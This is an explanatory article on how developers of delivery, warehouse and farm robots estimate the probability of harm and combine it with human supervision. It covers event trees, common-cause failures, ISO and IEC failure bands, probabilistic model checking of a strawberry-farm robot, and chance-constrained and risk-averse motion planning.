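# Probabilistic safety models and continuous human oversight in deployed robots

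## Why robots are deployed with both risk estimates and human supervisors

Robots now work in places their makers do not control. They carry food along city sidewalks, drive passengers, move stock in warehouses and take medicines through hospital corridors. No developer can show that such a robot will never hurt anyone, so developers estimate how probable harm is and try to keep that probability below some limit. They use the estimate to decide how much a robot may do on its own. Because the estimate may be wrong or too uncertain to act on, they also employ people who can watch the robots, advise them, drive them remotely or study what went wrong.

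### Hazard, risk, operating conditions and policy

A delivery robot is waiting at a street crossing. A van that may turn across its path is a *hazard*, a situation that can lead to harm. A robot that stops halfway and forces a wheelchair user out into traffic is also a hazard. *Risk* is the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and engineers usually state it per hour, per mile or per task. The *operating conditions*, which engineers call the "operational design domain", are the places, speeds, weather and tasks for which someone has approved the robot. Serve Robotics, an American company with more than 2,000 sidewalk robots, includes roadway types, speed range and environmental conditions in the definition in its annual report for 2025, *Form 10-K*. The *policy* is the program, often a trained neural network, that turns what the robot senses into an action, which at this crossing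 is either waiting or going.

Small probabilities matter because a fleet repeats the same task so often. In a hypothetical example, if 2,000 robots each made 40 crossings a day and one crossing in a million ended with a person hurt, someone would be hurt about every twelve days.

A robot's software might give a van a 50 percent chance of turning for two different reasons. Half of the vans at that corner may actually turn, with nothing the robot could measure to show what this one will do. Engineers call this randomness in the world aleatoric uncertainty. Or the estimate may reflect only a gap in the model, because the training data contained hardly any vans of this shape and the sun is low in the camera's view. Engineers call this epistemic uncertainty, and more data or a better view can reduce it.

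A risk estimate can be the same whether the uncertainty comes from randomness or from ignorance, but the sensible response differs. If the outcome is random, the robot needs to keep more distance or wait longer. If the robot lacks information, a person may be able to supply it. In Los Angeles, one of Serve's robots froze in front of a pet baby goat, co-founder MJ Burk Chun told a conference covered by Fortune (2025). Anyone looking through the robot's camera could have identified the goat at once, but they would have been little better than the software at predicting whether the van was about to turn.

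### Why testing leaves uncertainty behind

Testing reduces this ignorance, but it reveals little about rare events. Woowa Brothers, the South Korean company behind the Baemin delivery app, runs more than 20 robots in the Gangnam district of Seoul. They travel more than 7,000 kilometres a month autonomously, according to Lee (2026), in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help*. That fleet would encounter a once-in-100,000-kilometres event about every fourteen months, so a year without one would reveal little about how often it happens. Engineers can also test only for events that somebody has thought of, so they probably miss some.

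Surroundings also change after testing ends, as when scaffolding goes up, snow hides the kerb or a bus stop moves. Engineers use the term *distribution shift* for the difference between the situations a model was trained or calibrated on and those in which it is now used. Sometimes the fleet itself causes the change, because robots can crowd together in ways that do not occur when they are tested one at a time. In the late summer of 2026, several robots belonging to the company Coco blocked a Chicago sidewalk when a deployment error made them reroute simultaneously as they left their station, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026).

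Learned policies add another difficulty because engineers cannot list and check their branches as they can with hand-written navigation rules. Engineers mostly find out what a trained network does with a given camera image by running it on that image. In December 2026, Serve replaced its hand-coded rules with one learned policy that works from cameras and lidar, a laser distance sensor. *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* (Rojas, 2026) relays the company's figures for the early rollout, which show a third fewer interventions by supervisors and speeds more than 50 percent higher in difficult, crowded places. These figures show better service but do not establish that the robots became safer, since interventions fall when a robot errs less and also when its software flags trouble less often.

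Developers also cannot simply do more testing where it matters. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) points out that testing dangerous situations in the real world is itself dangerous, as well as slow and costly. Developers therefore rely on simulation, question-and-answer benchmarks and a limited number of hardware trials. They must then also estimate how well these methods predict a robot's behavior on a street or in a kitchen.

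### Harm beyond collisions

Sinha and colleagues also widen the range of harms that a risk estimate would have to cover. They write about generalist robots, which take instructions in ordinary language and might cook, clean and do repairs in the same home. By safety, roboticists have traditionally meant *physical safety*, which means keeping the robot and its surroundings out of a defined set of unsafe physical states, such as a collision, a fall or too much force on a person's arm. Once an engineer has defined that set, well-developed mathematics can bound the chance of entering it.

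*Semantic safety* concerns common-sense constraints that depend on what things are and how people use them. A robot should keep peanuts away from anyone allergic to them, cut up a blueberry before giving it to a baby, and never drape a blanket over a heater. It can't distinguish the blueberry from a harmless toy by the geometry of the movement alone. Sinha and colleagues think it is infeasible to list all such constraints. They treat physical and semantic safety as parts of one spectrum. Moving from physical to semantic, judgements depend more on context and harm takes longer to occur.

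How much a risk estimate and a human supervisor can each contribute to safety depends on how many ways a robot can cause harm and how quickly that harm develops. An estimate covers only the harms that somebody has listed, so a household robot may have a low estimated risk and still have many unlisted ways of hurting someone. A blanket on a heater may take minutes to catch fire, which gives a remote supervisor time to act, but a turning van may leave only a second. The paper uses imagined robots and gives no rates, so its examples show that such harms are possible but not how common they are.

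Sidewalk robots already encounter cases between the two ends. In Los Angeles, a Serve robot repeatedly bumped into a man's mobility scooter. The company said that nobody had been driving the robot remotely, and that the system meant to predict pedestrians' intentions and give way had instead made the robot get in the man's way (Rojas).

### From supervisory control to foundation models

The idea of a person overseeing a partly independent machine is about sixty years old. In the 1940s, Raymond Goertz of Argonne National Laboratory developed mechanical arms that let workers handle radioactive material from outside a shielded cell. The worker made every movement, and the arm copied it. This was impractical in space flight because a radio signal takes more than two and a half seconds to reach the Moon and return, so an operator has to move, wait for the picture and move again. William Ferrell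 and the MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan (1967) proposed a remote unit with its own computer that could make limited decisions under supervision from home base. In a later chapter on robots in space, Sheridan noted that this helps even without a delay when avoiding a collision or a dropped object requires a faster reaction than a distant operator can give, and the same reasoning applies to a delivery robot's brakes.

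Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, extended the analysis to underwater vehicles and manipulators. Sheridan called the arrangement *supervisory control*, and its fullest early account came from a US National Research Council workshop, reported in Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*. In the strict sense defined there, people give a computer its starting conditions, adjust it from time to time and read its reports, while the computer closes the control loop itself by sensing, acting and correcting without waiting for them. More broadly, the term covers a computer that only converts a person's commands into detailed movements, or raw data into a summary display.

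The human supervisor plans, instructs the computer, monitors it, intervenes when necessary and learns from the result. Monitoring and small adjustments form a fast loop, while lessons from the results change the plans much more slowly. One supervisor can oversee many machines. Sheridan and Hennessy acknowledged that the supervisor cannot be aware of everything that happens in a complex system, and that the system remains exposed to errors in the supervisor's decisions.

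Today, a foundation model, a large neural network that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks, replaces much of the programmed computer. *ROSA* (2026) describes "robot factories" in which general-purpose machines carry out known production tasks and people handle the exceptions, with Figure AI's humanoids at BMW and Amazon's warehouse fleets as early examples. This division of labour resembles the one Sheridan described, but the way people instruct the machine has changed more. In 1984, a supervisor programmed plans into a computer and could, in principle, read them back. Someone who tells a household robot to clean the kitchen relies on the model to supply what the instruction leaves out, such as the rule against mixing bleach and ammonia.

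### Four forms of supervision

Supervision of working robots takes four basic forms, and most operators combine several.

| Form | What the person does | What it can catch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Moves the robot moment by moment | Situations the policy cannot handle | Occupies one person per robot; from a distance, suffers from latency, the time a message takes between robot and person |
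| Continuous watching | Observes the robot as it works and can stop it or take over | Errors that the robot's software does not detect | Depends on attention through long quiet periods |
| Help on request | Responds when the software sends a call | Situations that the software flags | Never hears of errors the software makes with confidence |
| Review afterwards | Studies recordings, incidents and fleet figures | Patterns across many trips | Comes too late for anyone already hurt |

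*HELP* (2026), a method for improving robot policies through supervised practice, splits the first two jobs between two people who look after twelve robots. A floor operator watches the robots on site, resets their work and can use a portable keyboard to force any of them into a takeover state. A teleoperator then moves that robot remotely. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) shifts the human work towards review. People label how each attempt ended and reset the scene, while up to 96 robots improve from records of their own attempts. These ratios come from training, where a person can reset a failed attempt, which isn't possible when a robot is crossing a street.

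General writing on AI oversight uses slightly different categories. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) places a person "in the loop" to approve each decision, "on the loop" to monitor and handle exceptions, or "over the loop" to set objectives and review overall performance. Approving every decision is the strongest form of control but also the slowest, and people with a heavy workload start approving decisions without properly reviewing them. The phrase "human in the loop" has an even less precise meaning because it has several origins. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to aviation, where the person prevents harm, to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises an action, and to machine learning, where the person's corrections train the next model.

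A remote operator at a delivery company may do all of these jobs in one shift, but doing one well does not ensure that the others are done well. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) observes that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level error in carrying it out. For example, an operator who clears a robot to cross a street has not checked the path its wheels will take.

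### What "continuous oversight" can mean

A company that promises continuous human oversight may mean either that a person watches every robot at every moment, or that staff can be reached at every moment while nobody is watching most of the robots. Serve Robotics' descriptions contain elements of both. In its annual report, the company says that remote supervisors monitor the fleet by video and can assist robots, for instance at intersections. It also says that the robots can drive in certain environments without a supervisor overseeing their movement, which lets one person cover several deliveries. On its website, it describes operators who are "available to step in when needed".

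The first difference is cost. Watching takes a person's time whether or not anything happens. An on-call service needs enough staff for its busy periods, but otherwise its labour cost depends on the number of calls. BTW Media notes that frequent calls from crossings, blocked ramps or places with poor reception would reduce the savings from automation. Rojas reports that in Seoul, interventions per delivery have fallen to about an eighth of their original level, and one operator now supervises more than 20 robots, up from a limit of two or three.

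The two arrangements also catch different dangerous situations. Let *d* be the share of dangerous situations that the robot's software detects, and *h* the share of those that a helper resolves in time. Help on request then resolves *d* × *h* of all dangerous situations. If *d* is 90 percent and *h* is 95 percent, it resolves 85.5 percent. Of the remaining 14.5 percent, 10 percentage points are situations the software didn't detect, so no one was called. Hiring more helpers can raise *h* but not *d*. A person watching the robot could catch some of the undetected situations, but only while paying attention, and attention fades when a robot rarely fails.

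Published fleet figures can hide how often people are involved. The Baemin robots cover 99.2 percent of their distance without human intervention, but Lee's headline gives the figure as 99.2 percent of journeys, a much stronger claim. On a 2.5-kilometre trip, the remaining 0.8 percent is 20 metres, roughly the width of a broad street, so a fleet that needed a person at one crossing on every trip could report the same figure.

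Sinha and colleagues prefer having robots request help to having people oversee them constantly, but they warn that measures of uncertainty will miss some dangerous situations and that a robot that asks too often will overwhelm its operators and add delay. Serve Robotics tells investors that fully autonomous machines take far more time and capital than machines that can rely on occasional human support, especially for safety-critical decisions. It also says that robots that depend mainly on human oversight cannot reach the highest level of safety, because people make mistakes, and it designs its robots to brake against a supervisor's command if that command risks a collision. These positions are compatible if people make the decisions that need judgement and the robot handles immediate reactions such as braking. Fleet records are still needed to show whether this design works.

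### From estimate to fallback

Before the robot reaches the crossing, its developer has calculated a risk for the approved operating conditions. At the kerb, the software estimates the danger of the next movement and selects an action. If no action is safe enough, or the estimate is too uncertain, the software sends a request to a person, who looks at the street through the robot's cameras and responds. The response may be *remote assistance*, which is advice while the robot's own system keeps control of its movement (robotaxi companies use it too), or *remote driving*, which is direct control from a distance. If the response is late or wrong, or the connection fails, the robot needs a *minimal risk condition*, a stable state that it tries to reach when it cannot continue, usually a stop in a safe place. The middle of a road is seldom safe, so before the robot leaves the kerb, the developer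 has to have decided where it can stop.

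## Calculating risk before a robot is deployed

Before deploying a robot, a developer has to predict how often it will cause accidents, with few past accidents to learn from. Engineers list the hazards, rate how severe the harm from each could be and how often people would come near it, and decide what rate of harm they will tolerate. They estimate how likely each sensor, program and person meant to prevent an injury is to fail. Then they combine these probabilities to predict the rate of harm, and add protections until it falls below the rate they will tolerate.

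### Listing and rating hazards

No single method finds every hazard, so engineers usually combine several. In failure mode and effects analysis, they ask how each component could fail and what would follow. In fault tree analysis, they start from an accident and work backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. They use system-theoretic process analysis to look for accidents in which no component fails, such as when an operator restarts a robot while a colleague is still inside its work area.

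In *Probabilistic model-checking of collaborative robots* (2024), Guevara, Khalid and colleagues listed eight possible failures for the Thorvald II, a four-wheeled farm robot from the Norwegian company Saga Robotics. Depending on its equipment, the robot carries trays of strawberries for human pickers, picks fruit itself, or treats the plants with ultraviolet light to control mildew. The light can burn the skin and eyes of anyone who comes within 7 metres. The robot may, for example, notice a person too late, misread a picker's hand signal or fail to register that it has hit someone. One of the eight is a human failure, in which a visitor doesn't understand the robot's warning lights and voice messages.

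Engineers then place each hazard in a matrix of severity and probability. In one case, a worker approaches from the side while the robot is moving between rows with its lamp on. Guevara's group rated this case "critical" and "probable". *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (Adam, Ye and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the same case. Exposure matters a great deal, because the same lamp is a much smaller risk in a locked tunnel than in one that visitors can enter.

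*Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots* (Gleirscher and Calinescu, 2020) orders protections by when they act. Fences and interlocks keep people and robots apart. If someone gets in anyway, sensors can slow or stop the robot. If contact still occurs, soft surfaces and limits on force reduce the injury, and an emergency stop can keep it from getting worse.

### An event tree for one collision

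An event tree starts with one event and branches wherever a protection can work or fail. In the following invented example, a robot carries goods through a warehouse, and the developer will tolerate at most 0.2 injuries per million operating hours.

| What has to happen | Assumed frequency | Resulting rate per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| A person enters the robot's path | Once per 100 hours | 10,000 |
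| The robot's perception misses the person | 1 time in 1,000 | 10 |
| The person fails to step away | 1 time in 10 | 1 |
| A remote supervisor fails to stop the robot | 1 time in 10 | 0.1 |

Without the supervisor, the robot would injure one person per million hours, five times the tolerable rate of 0.2. A supervisor who catches 90 percent of the remaining cases lowers the rate to 0.1 per million hours, which meets the target.

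However, multiplying the numbers is correct only if each probability takes account of the failures before it. The supervisor has to catch 90 percent of the cases in which perception has already failed, and these may be unusually difficult. Suppose that half of the perception failures come from low sun or a dirty lens, and that the supervisor watches video from the same camera. The supervisor then misses every case in that half, which leaves 0.5 injuries per million hours. Catching 90 percent of the other half leaves another 0.05. The total is 0.55, so the design misses its target, and the supervisor prevents 45 percent of injuries instead of 90. For a fleet of 1,000 robots working ten hours a day, that means about two injuries a year instead of one every two or three years.

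Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, because one cause disables several protections at once. If *f* is the rate at which people enter the path, *p* the chance that perception misses them, *q* the chance that they fail to step away, *h* the share that the supervisor catches when the video works, and *β* the share of perception failures that also blind the supervisor, then:

injury rate = *f* × *p* × *q* × [*β* + (1 − *β*)(1 − *h*)]

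Even a *β* of 5 percent raises the rate to 0.145 per million hours, nearly 50 percent higher than if failures were independent. To stay below 0.2, the developer has to keep *β* below about 11 percent. A second supervisor watching the same video would not lower *β*, but giving the supervisor a separate camera or a different type of sensor might.

The 1 in 10 figures for the supervisor and the bystander are *human error probabilities*. Analysts usually start with an error rate for a general type of task and adjust it for training, stress and the time available. The method suits trained people doing defined work, so it fits a supervisor at a console better than a visitor who has never seen the robot. Even for the supervisor, a single figure is a simplification because attention fades during quiet periods.

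### Hourly failure bands for machinery

Factory engineers have standard scales for how reliable a protection must be. ISO 13849, which covers the safety-related parts of machine controls, has five *performance levels*, from a to e. Each level is a range for how often a safety function fails dangerously, meaning that it would not work when needed. The ranges below come from Keyence's *PL (Performance Level)*, which reproduces the 2006 edition, converted into failures per million hours.

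| Performance level | Dangerous failures per million hours | Average time to a failure in one machine running nonstop |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10 to 100 | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 to 10 | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 1 to 3 | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 0.1 to 1 | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

The 2006 edition called this measure a probability per hour. The 2023 edition calls it an "average frequency of a dangerous failure per hour". DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, says the change has no technical effect.

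IEC 61508, a standard for electronic safety systems in many industries, defines *safety integrity levels*, or SILs. For functions in frequent or continuous use, SIL 1 covers 1 to 10 dangerous failures per million hours, SIL 2 covers 0.1 to 1 and SIL 3 covers 0.01 to 0.1. SIL 2 therefore covers the same range as performance level d. For functions that a machine seldom needs, the levels refer to the chance of failure each time the function is needed.

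Engineers calculate these rates from data about a machine's parts, because nobody can test a machine for a thousand years. Keyence's *PL Parameters* lists the main inputs: the structure of the system, such as whether a second channel can take over; the average time before a component fails dangerously; the share of dangerous failures that self-tests detect; and the precautions against common-cause failure. Self-test coverage counts as "high" only if the tests detect at least 99 percent of dangerous failures. In 2026, ISO added a more flexible method, which iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery* summarises. The engineer describes the system as a set of states, such as "both channels working" or "one channel failed", and calculates how often it moves from one to another.

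ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, specifies which level each function needs. Under the 2011 edition, safety functions generally had to reach performance level d with a category 3 structure, in which a single fault does not disable the function. The 2025 edition instead sets a default level for each function, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. The default is level d or SIL 2 for a protective stop, which a light curtain or scanner can trigger, and for the function that holds a robot to its reduced speed of at most 250 millimetres per second. The default for an emergency stop, which a person triggers by pressing a button, is only level c or SIL 1, so a designer who follows the defaults relies more on the automatic stop than on the human one. Robots too weak to pose a significant hazard usually need only level b. The number of required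 safety functions has also grown, from a few to more than 20, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*.

Designers may depart from a default if they carry out a more thorough risk assessment. In KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), product manager Markus Winter explained that the draft of the new edition also let a function do without the category 3 structure if it reached SIL 2 with fewer than 0.443 dangerous failures per million hours. Winter wondered whether this would lead to robots with a single safety channel. A calculated failure rate is only as reliable as the component data behind it, whereas a second channel gives some protection even if those data are wrong, provided that the same cause doesn't disable both.

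A performance level also doesn't directly measure how often people are injured. In the warehouse example, perception misses a person 10 times per million hours, ten times the upper limit of level d, but the robot injures only one person per million hours because most people step away. Conversely, a scanner whose electronics meet level d may still fail to stop the robot for somebody lying on the floor below its beam.

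### Fatality targets for vehicles and drones

The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 requires manufacturers of automated road vehicles to define acceptance criteria and show that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services. A footnote gives an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one per 10 million hours, based on accidents involving buses, coaches, trucks and cars. For vehicles averaging 30 kilometres an hour, this is one death per 300 million kilometres.

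The figure is less binding than a legal limit. According to the footnote, it "could be considered" when such vehicles enter the market, and a manufacturer may use a different measure if it can show an equivalent absence of unreasonable risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added requirements for automated valet parking but did not change the footnote.

The boundary between performance levels d and e is also 0.1 per million hours, but it is a rate of failures, not deaths. Converting a failure rate into a death rate requires estimating how often a failure coincides with a person in danger, how often the person escapes and how often the injury is fatal. If one in 20 injuries in the warehouse example were fatal, the robot would cause 0.05 deaths per million hours without a supervisor. Developers therefore have to specify which harms a target counts, because this robot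 would meet the EU's indicative figure for road vehicles while injuring people at five times the rate its developer had decided to tolerate.

Averages can also hide a dangerous situation. The regulation requires the manufacturer to show that the automated system is no riskier than manual driving, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario, so good results on quiet roads cannot compensate for bad ones at pedestrian crossings. The hazard analysis must also cover mistakes by a remote operator and loss of the connection, so human supervision counts as a possible source of failure as well as a protection.

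Drone operators in Europe use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), which gives exposure a larger role. They begin with the drone's size and speed, the number of people beneath its route and the other aircraft it might meet. After allowing for measures that reduce these risks, they arrive at one of six assurance levels, which determines how reliable the operation must be and how much evidence the operator must supply. A drone above an empty field can face much lighter requirements than the same drone above a crowd. ISO 10218 also lets a designer take such differences into account, but only by departing from its defaults.

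### Checking every path through a model

The warehouse tree has four steps in a fixed order, but on a farm, a visitor may walk towards the robot, notice a warning light, hesitate and then come closer, while the robot warns, stops and starts again. There are soon too many possible sequences to draw. In *probabilistic model checking*, an engineer describes the robot, its sensors and the people nearby as a set of states, with a probability for each move between states. A program then calculates the probability of reaching a dangerous state over every possible path, including rare ones that a simulation might miss. PRISM is a widely used program for this.

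Guevara and colleagues used PRISM to model the Thorvald II in three jobs: treating plants, carrying trays and picking. They described a person by training, movement, awareness of the danger, gestures and distance from the robot. Untrained people in the tunnels keep walking towards the robot until they become aware of the danger. The team then set failure probabilities for three versions of the safety system, which they called ideal, regular and worst. These are some of their assumptions:

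| Assumed probability | Ideal | Regular | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector fails to notice in time a person 3.6 metres away in the same row | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Robot misreads a hand signal | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Contact sensor misses a collision | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Untrained person understands the warning lights | 80% | 70% | 50% |

The result is the probability of at least one injury during a complete job, such as treating five rows, so it cannot be compared directly with an hourly band. Where the model leaves a choice open, PRISM calculates the highest probability that any sequence of choices could produce. The largest version of the model had about 173,000 states, and PRISM took roughly nine seconds to check one type of injury.

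Guevara and colleagues conclude that a robot with robust perception can still harm untrained people during light treatment, with a probability of around 41 percent. That figure is for the worst version of the safety system, with a 10 percent chance each of an unplanned encounter and a detector failure. For the ideal version, with those chances unchanged, the probability is 17.8 percent, which would still be far too high for any farm.

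Comparing the settings is more informative. In the ideal version, the probability of injury rises from 17.8 percent to only 20.8 percent if the detector always fails, but to 88.7 percent if an unplanned encounter is certain. Guevara and colleagues therefore recommend keeping people out of the tunnels during treatment, training everyone on the farm and making the warnings easier to understand.

Training can only reduce risk so far when the job requires people to approach the robot. When the robot is carrying trays, trained pickers approach it on purpose and direct it with gestures. If the robot always misreads the gestures, the probability of an injury during the job is 78.9 percent in the ideal version, even with only a 10 percent chance of an unplanned encounter. The probability falls to 69.7 percent in the regular version, although the safety system is worse. This is probably because the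 team also assumed that workers gesture less often in the regular version, which gives the robot fewer gestures to misread.

Adam and colleagues studied the same light treatment. They used a modelling language called RoboChart to draw interacting diagrams of the robot, the detector and the person, and software converted these into a PRISM model. They counted a person as injured if the person came within 3 metres of the robot while it was changing rows. Their high-performance detector notices a person 99 percent of the time, while their ordinary one does so 70 percent of the time between 3 and 7 metres and 40 percent of the time beyond that. They also varied the person's behavior, from a curious visitor who always comes closer to an aware one who takes the last step into the danger zone only 30 percent of the time.

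The ordinary detector made injury about ten times less likely than having no working detector, and the high-performance detector made it about a hundred times less likely. Adam and colleagues equate these reductions with SIL 1 and SIL 2. Greater awareness also reduced the risk, but not to an acceptable level. The SIL labels are best read as requirements for a future detector, because the accuracy figures were assumed rather than achieved by a physical detector.

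One study favours controlling access and the other favours buying a better detector, probably because they define harm differently and their robots react at different times. In Guevara's model, seeing someone beyond 7 metres only triggers warnings. The robot is supposed to stop when the person is 7 metres away, but anyone who comes that close to an active lamp already counts as injured, so a better detector has little opportunity to help. In Adam's model, the robot pauses as soon as it detects someone, and the person can walk several more metres before counting as injured. Neither model includes how long the light shines on the person, which largely determines how serious a real injury would be.

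Engineers can also use PRISM to choose a safety controller. Gleirscher and Calinescu modelled a cell at a British factory where an operator, a robot arm and a spot welder work together. If the operator comes too close to the welding spot, a controller might stop everything, or switch off the welder and let the robot continue in a safer mode. Their method searches the possible controllers for one that meets the safety requirements while interrupting work as little as possible. The result also depends on assumed numbers, including a 20 percent chance of an accident if the system fails to detect the operator near the welder or reacts too late.

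### How far to trust the numbers

Much of the criticism of these calculations concerns their inputs. Guevara and colleagues call their study theoretical and state that they used no data. Their "ideal" detector misses a person at 3.6 metres one time in ten, a hundred times as often as perception fails in the warehouse example. A probability such as 17.8 percent therefore follows exactly from the assumptions but does not estimate how often a Thorvald II injures anyone.

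Hidden common causes are harder to correct, because engineers can include only the ones they think of. In the light-treatment example that Guevara and colleagues publish in full, the detector has an independent chance of detecting the person at each distance. If it fails one time in ten at each of three distances, it misses the person at all three only once in a thousand. But mud on the lens would be there at every distance, and if mud caused all the failures, the detector would miss the person at all three one time in ten. A fleet can also have common causes, such as a faulty software update that reaches every robot on the same day.

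Learned software raises a more basic difficulty, because engineers calculate hourly failure bands largely from the rates at which parts fail. ISO's newer method requires these rates to be constant, and iTeh Standards' *ISO/DTR 13849-3* notes that users must verify that this assumption fits their system. A neural network fails when the camera supplies an image it handles badly, not when a part wears out, so its failure rate depends on how often such images occur and can change with any distribution shift. A second copy of the network would not help the way a second relay does, because both copies would make the same mistake with the same image.

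Adam (2025) argues that standards such as IEC 61508 often address conventional, deterministic systems and may not fully cover autonomous robots. The larger problem is probably not knowing which images will cause a trained network to make errors, or how often those images will occur. Non-determinism is probably a smaller problem, since a trained network can give the same output for the same image every time.

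Defenders of the approach reply that a model with rough numbers can still be useful, because it shows which assumption matters most. The warehouse example supports them. Starting from 0.55 injuries per million hours, improving the supervisor's catch rate from 90 to 99 percent lowers the rate only to 0.505. Reducing the share of common-cause failures from half to a tenth lowers it to 0.19, just below the target. The developer should therefore spend the money on a separate camera. This advice doesn't depend on how often people enter the path, because that number multiplies every result equally.

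The reply is weaker when the structure of the model is in doubt. Guevara and Adam started from overlapping hazard lists for the same treatment but ranked the protections differently. More precise probabilities alone would not settle the disagreement, because they would first need to agree on when the robot stops and when exposure to the light becomes an injury. A calculation made before deployment is therefore better evidence for choosing between designs than for a particular injury rate, which needs testing against records from working fleets.

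Some of the missing information becomes available only once the robot is moving. Guevara and colleagues propose running their model during operation, taking failure probabilities from the current noise in the robot's sensors instead of a table of assumptions. Nine seconds would be far too long for a robot with a person a few metres ahead, but the model could be much smaller if it only had to cover a short period into the future.

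## Estimating the risk of the robot's next movement

A robot moving among people updates its risk estimate many times a second. Its sensors locate each person nearby, a forecasting program predicts where they will be over the next second or more, and a planner chooses a movement that keeps the robot far enough from them. Because the forecast may be wrong, the planner needs a rule for how much extra distance to leave.

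### From a forecast to a safety margin

The usual rule is a *chance constraint*, which keeps the probability of an unsafe event below a chosen limit. If the robot should not come within a distance *r* of a person, the constraint on a planned movement is:

P(distance < *r*) ≤ *δ*

Here *δ* is the limit, for example 1 percent. To satisfy it, the planner stays at least *r* + *m* from the person's predicted position, where *m* is a safety margin. The robot then comes too close only if the person turns out to be more than *m* nearer than predicted. Suppose that these errors follow a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of *σ*. The chance of an error larger than *m* is 1 − Φ(*m*/*σ*), where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. Setting this chance equal to *δ* gives the margin:

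*m* = *z* × *σ*, where Φ(*z*) = 1 − *δ*

For a forecast error of 0.2 metres, the margins are:

| Limit on the chance of coming too close | *z* | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 0.26 m |
| 1% | 2.33 | 0.47 m |
| 0.01% | 3.72 | 0.74 m |
| 0.0001% | 4.75 | 0.95 m |

Making the limit a hundred times stricter, from 1 percent to 0.01 percent, adds only 27 centimetres. The increase is this small because the formula uses a bell curve, whose thin tails give very large errors almost no probability. But people sometimes turn round or break into a run. Busellato, Cunico and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Aware-Predictive Control Barrier Functions*, tested a neural network that forecasts where a worker's hand will be up to a second later. Its 90 percent ranges were well calibrated and contained 90.7 percent of the true positions. Its 99 percent ranges contained only 97.6 percent, so errors beyond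 them were more than twice as common as the network's estimates implied.

The margin also depends on how far ahead the robot has to forecast. The same network's average error grew from 0.5 centimetres at 0.1 seconds ahead to 3.5 centimetres at 0.5 seconds and 7.3 centimetres at one second. A slow robot can stop sooner, so it can rely on shorter forecasts and keep smaller margins.

### A limit per step is not a limit per journey

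A chance constraint often limits the risk of a single step, but risk accumulates over a journey. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which a robot meets a person head-on in a corridor and makes 80 decisions in eight seconds. If each decision carried an independent 1 percent chance of an unsafe event, the chance of at least one during the encounter would be 1 − 0.99⁸⁰, or about 55 percent.

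In practice, errors cluster. A forecaster that wrongly predicts someone will pass on the left will probably still be wrong a tenth of a second later, so the true figure lies somewhere between 1 and 55 percent. An engineer who does not know how strongly the errors cluster can still rely on the fact that the chance of at least one failure is never greater than the sum of the chances at each step. To keep the chance of failure on a 100-step journey below 1 percent, the engineer limits it to 0.01 percent at each step, which increases the margin in the example from 0.47 to 0.74 metres. A ten-minute trip with ten decisions a second has 6,000 steps and would need a margin of about 0.93 metres to stay below the same 1 percent limit. Calculating a margin that large depends on errors so rare that few developers have enough data to check whether the bell curve still fits.

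### Averaging the worst outcomes

A chance constraint limits how often something goes wrong, regardless of how badly. *Conditional value at risk* takes both into account. Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Aware Robotics*, define it with the help of *value at risk*, a cutoff that the cost of an action exceeds in no more than a chosen share *β* of cases. Conditional value at risk is the average cost within that worst share. With *β* at 1 percent and 1,000 equally likely outcomes, it is the average of the ten worst. For a cost *X*, the exact definition is:

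CVaR = the minimum over *z* of { *z* + E[max(0, *X* − *z*)] / *β* }

In a made-up example, a robot can get past a pedestrian in three ways. The penalties are on an arbitrary scale where a serious collision counts as 100.

| Movement | What may happen | Chance of contact | Average cost | Conditional value at risk at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in front quickly | 0.9% chance of a collision costing 100 | 0.9% | 0.9 | 90 |
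| Edge past slowly | 2% chance of a light brush costing 1 | 2% | 0.02 | 1 |
| Take a detour | A certain delay costing 1 | 0% | 1 | 1 |

A 1 percent limit on the probability of contact allows the robot to cut in front but not to edge past. Conditional value at risk, the average over the worst 1 percent of outcomes, ranks edging past above cutting in front, because almost all of the worst 1 percent of outcomes from cutting in front are serious collisions. It also ranks the detour above cutting in front, whereas the plain average slightly favors cutting in front. If every possible contact were equally severe, ranking by conditional value at risk would generally agree with ranking by probability of contact. The measure therefore matters most for robots that can cause anything from a light touch to a crushed hand.

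Conditional value at risk is also better than value at risk for combining risks. Suppose the robot cuts in front of two people, with a 0.9 percent chance of hitting each. The value at risk at 1 percent is zero for either person alone but 100 for both together, because the chance of hitting at least one is about 1.8 percent. The conditional value at risk for both together can never exceed the sum of the separate values. Akella and colleagues note that value at risk lacks this property, which limits its use when a robot must assess several risks together.

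Conditional value at risk also gives some protection against a bad forecast, because it equals the highest average loss over a set of alternative forecasts. At the 1 percent level, these alternatives can make any outcome up to 100 times as likely as the original forecast does. However, they cannot include an outcome that the original forecast treats as impossible. If the forecast gives no probability to a child being behind a parked van, averaging the worst outcomes does not account for that danger. The measure is also hard to estimate, since only ten of every 1,000 simulated outcomes contribute to the 1 percent figure.

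### Filters that alter a planned movement

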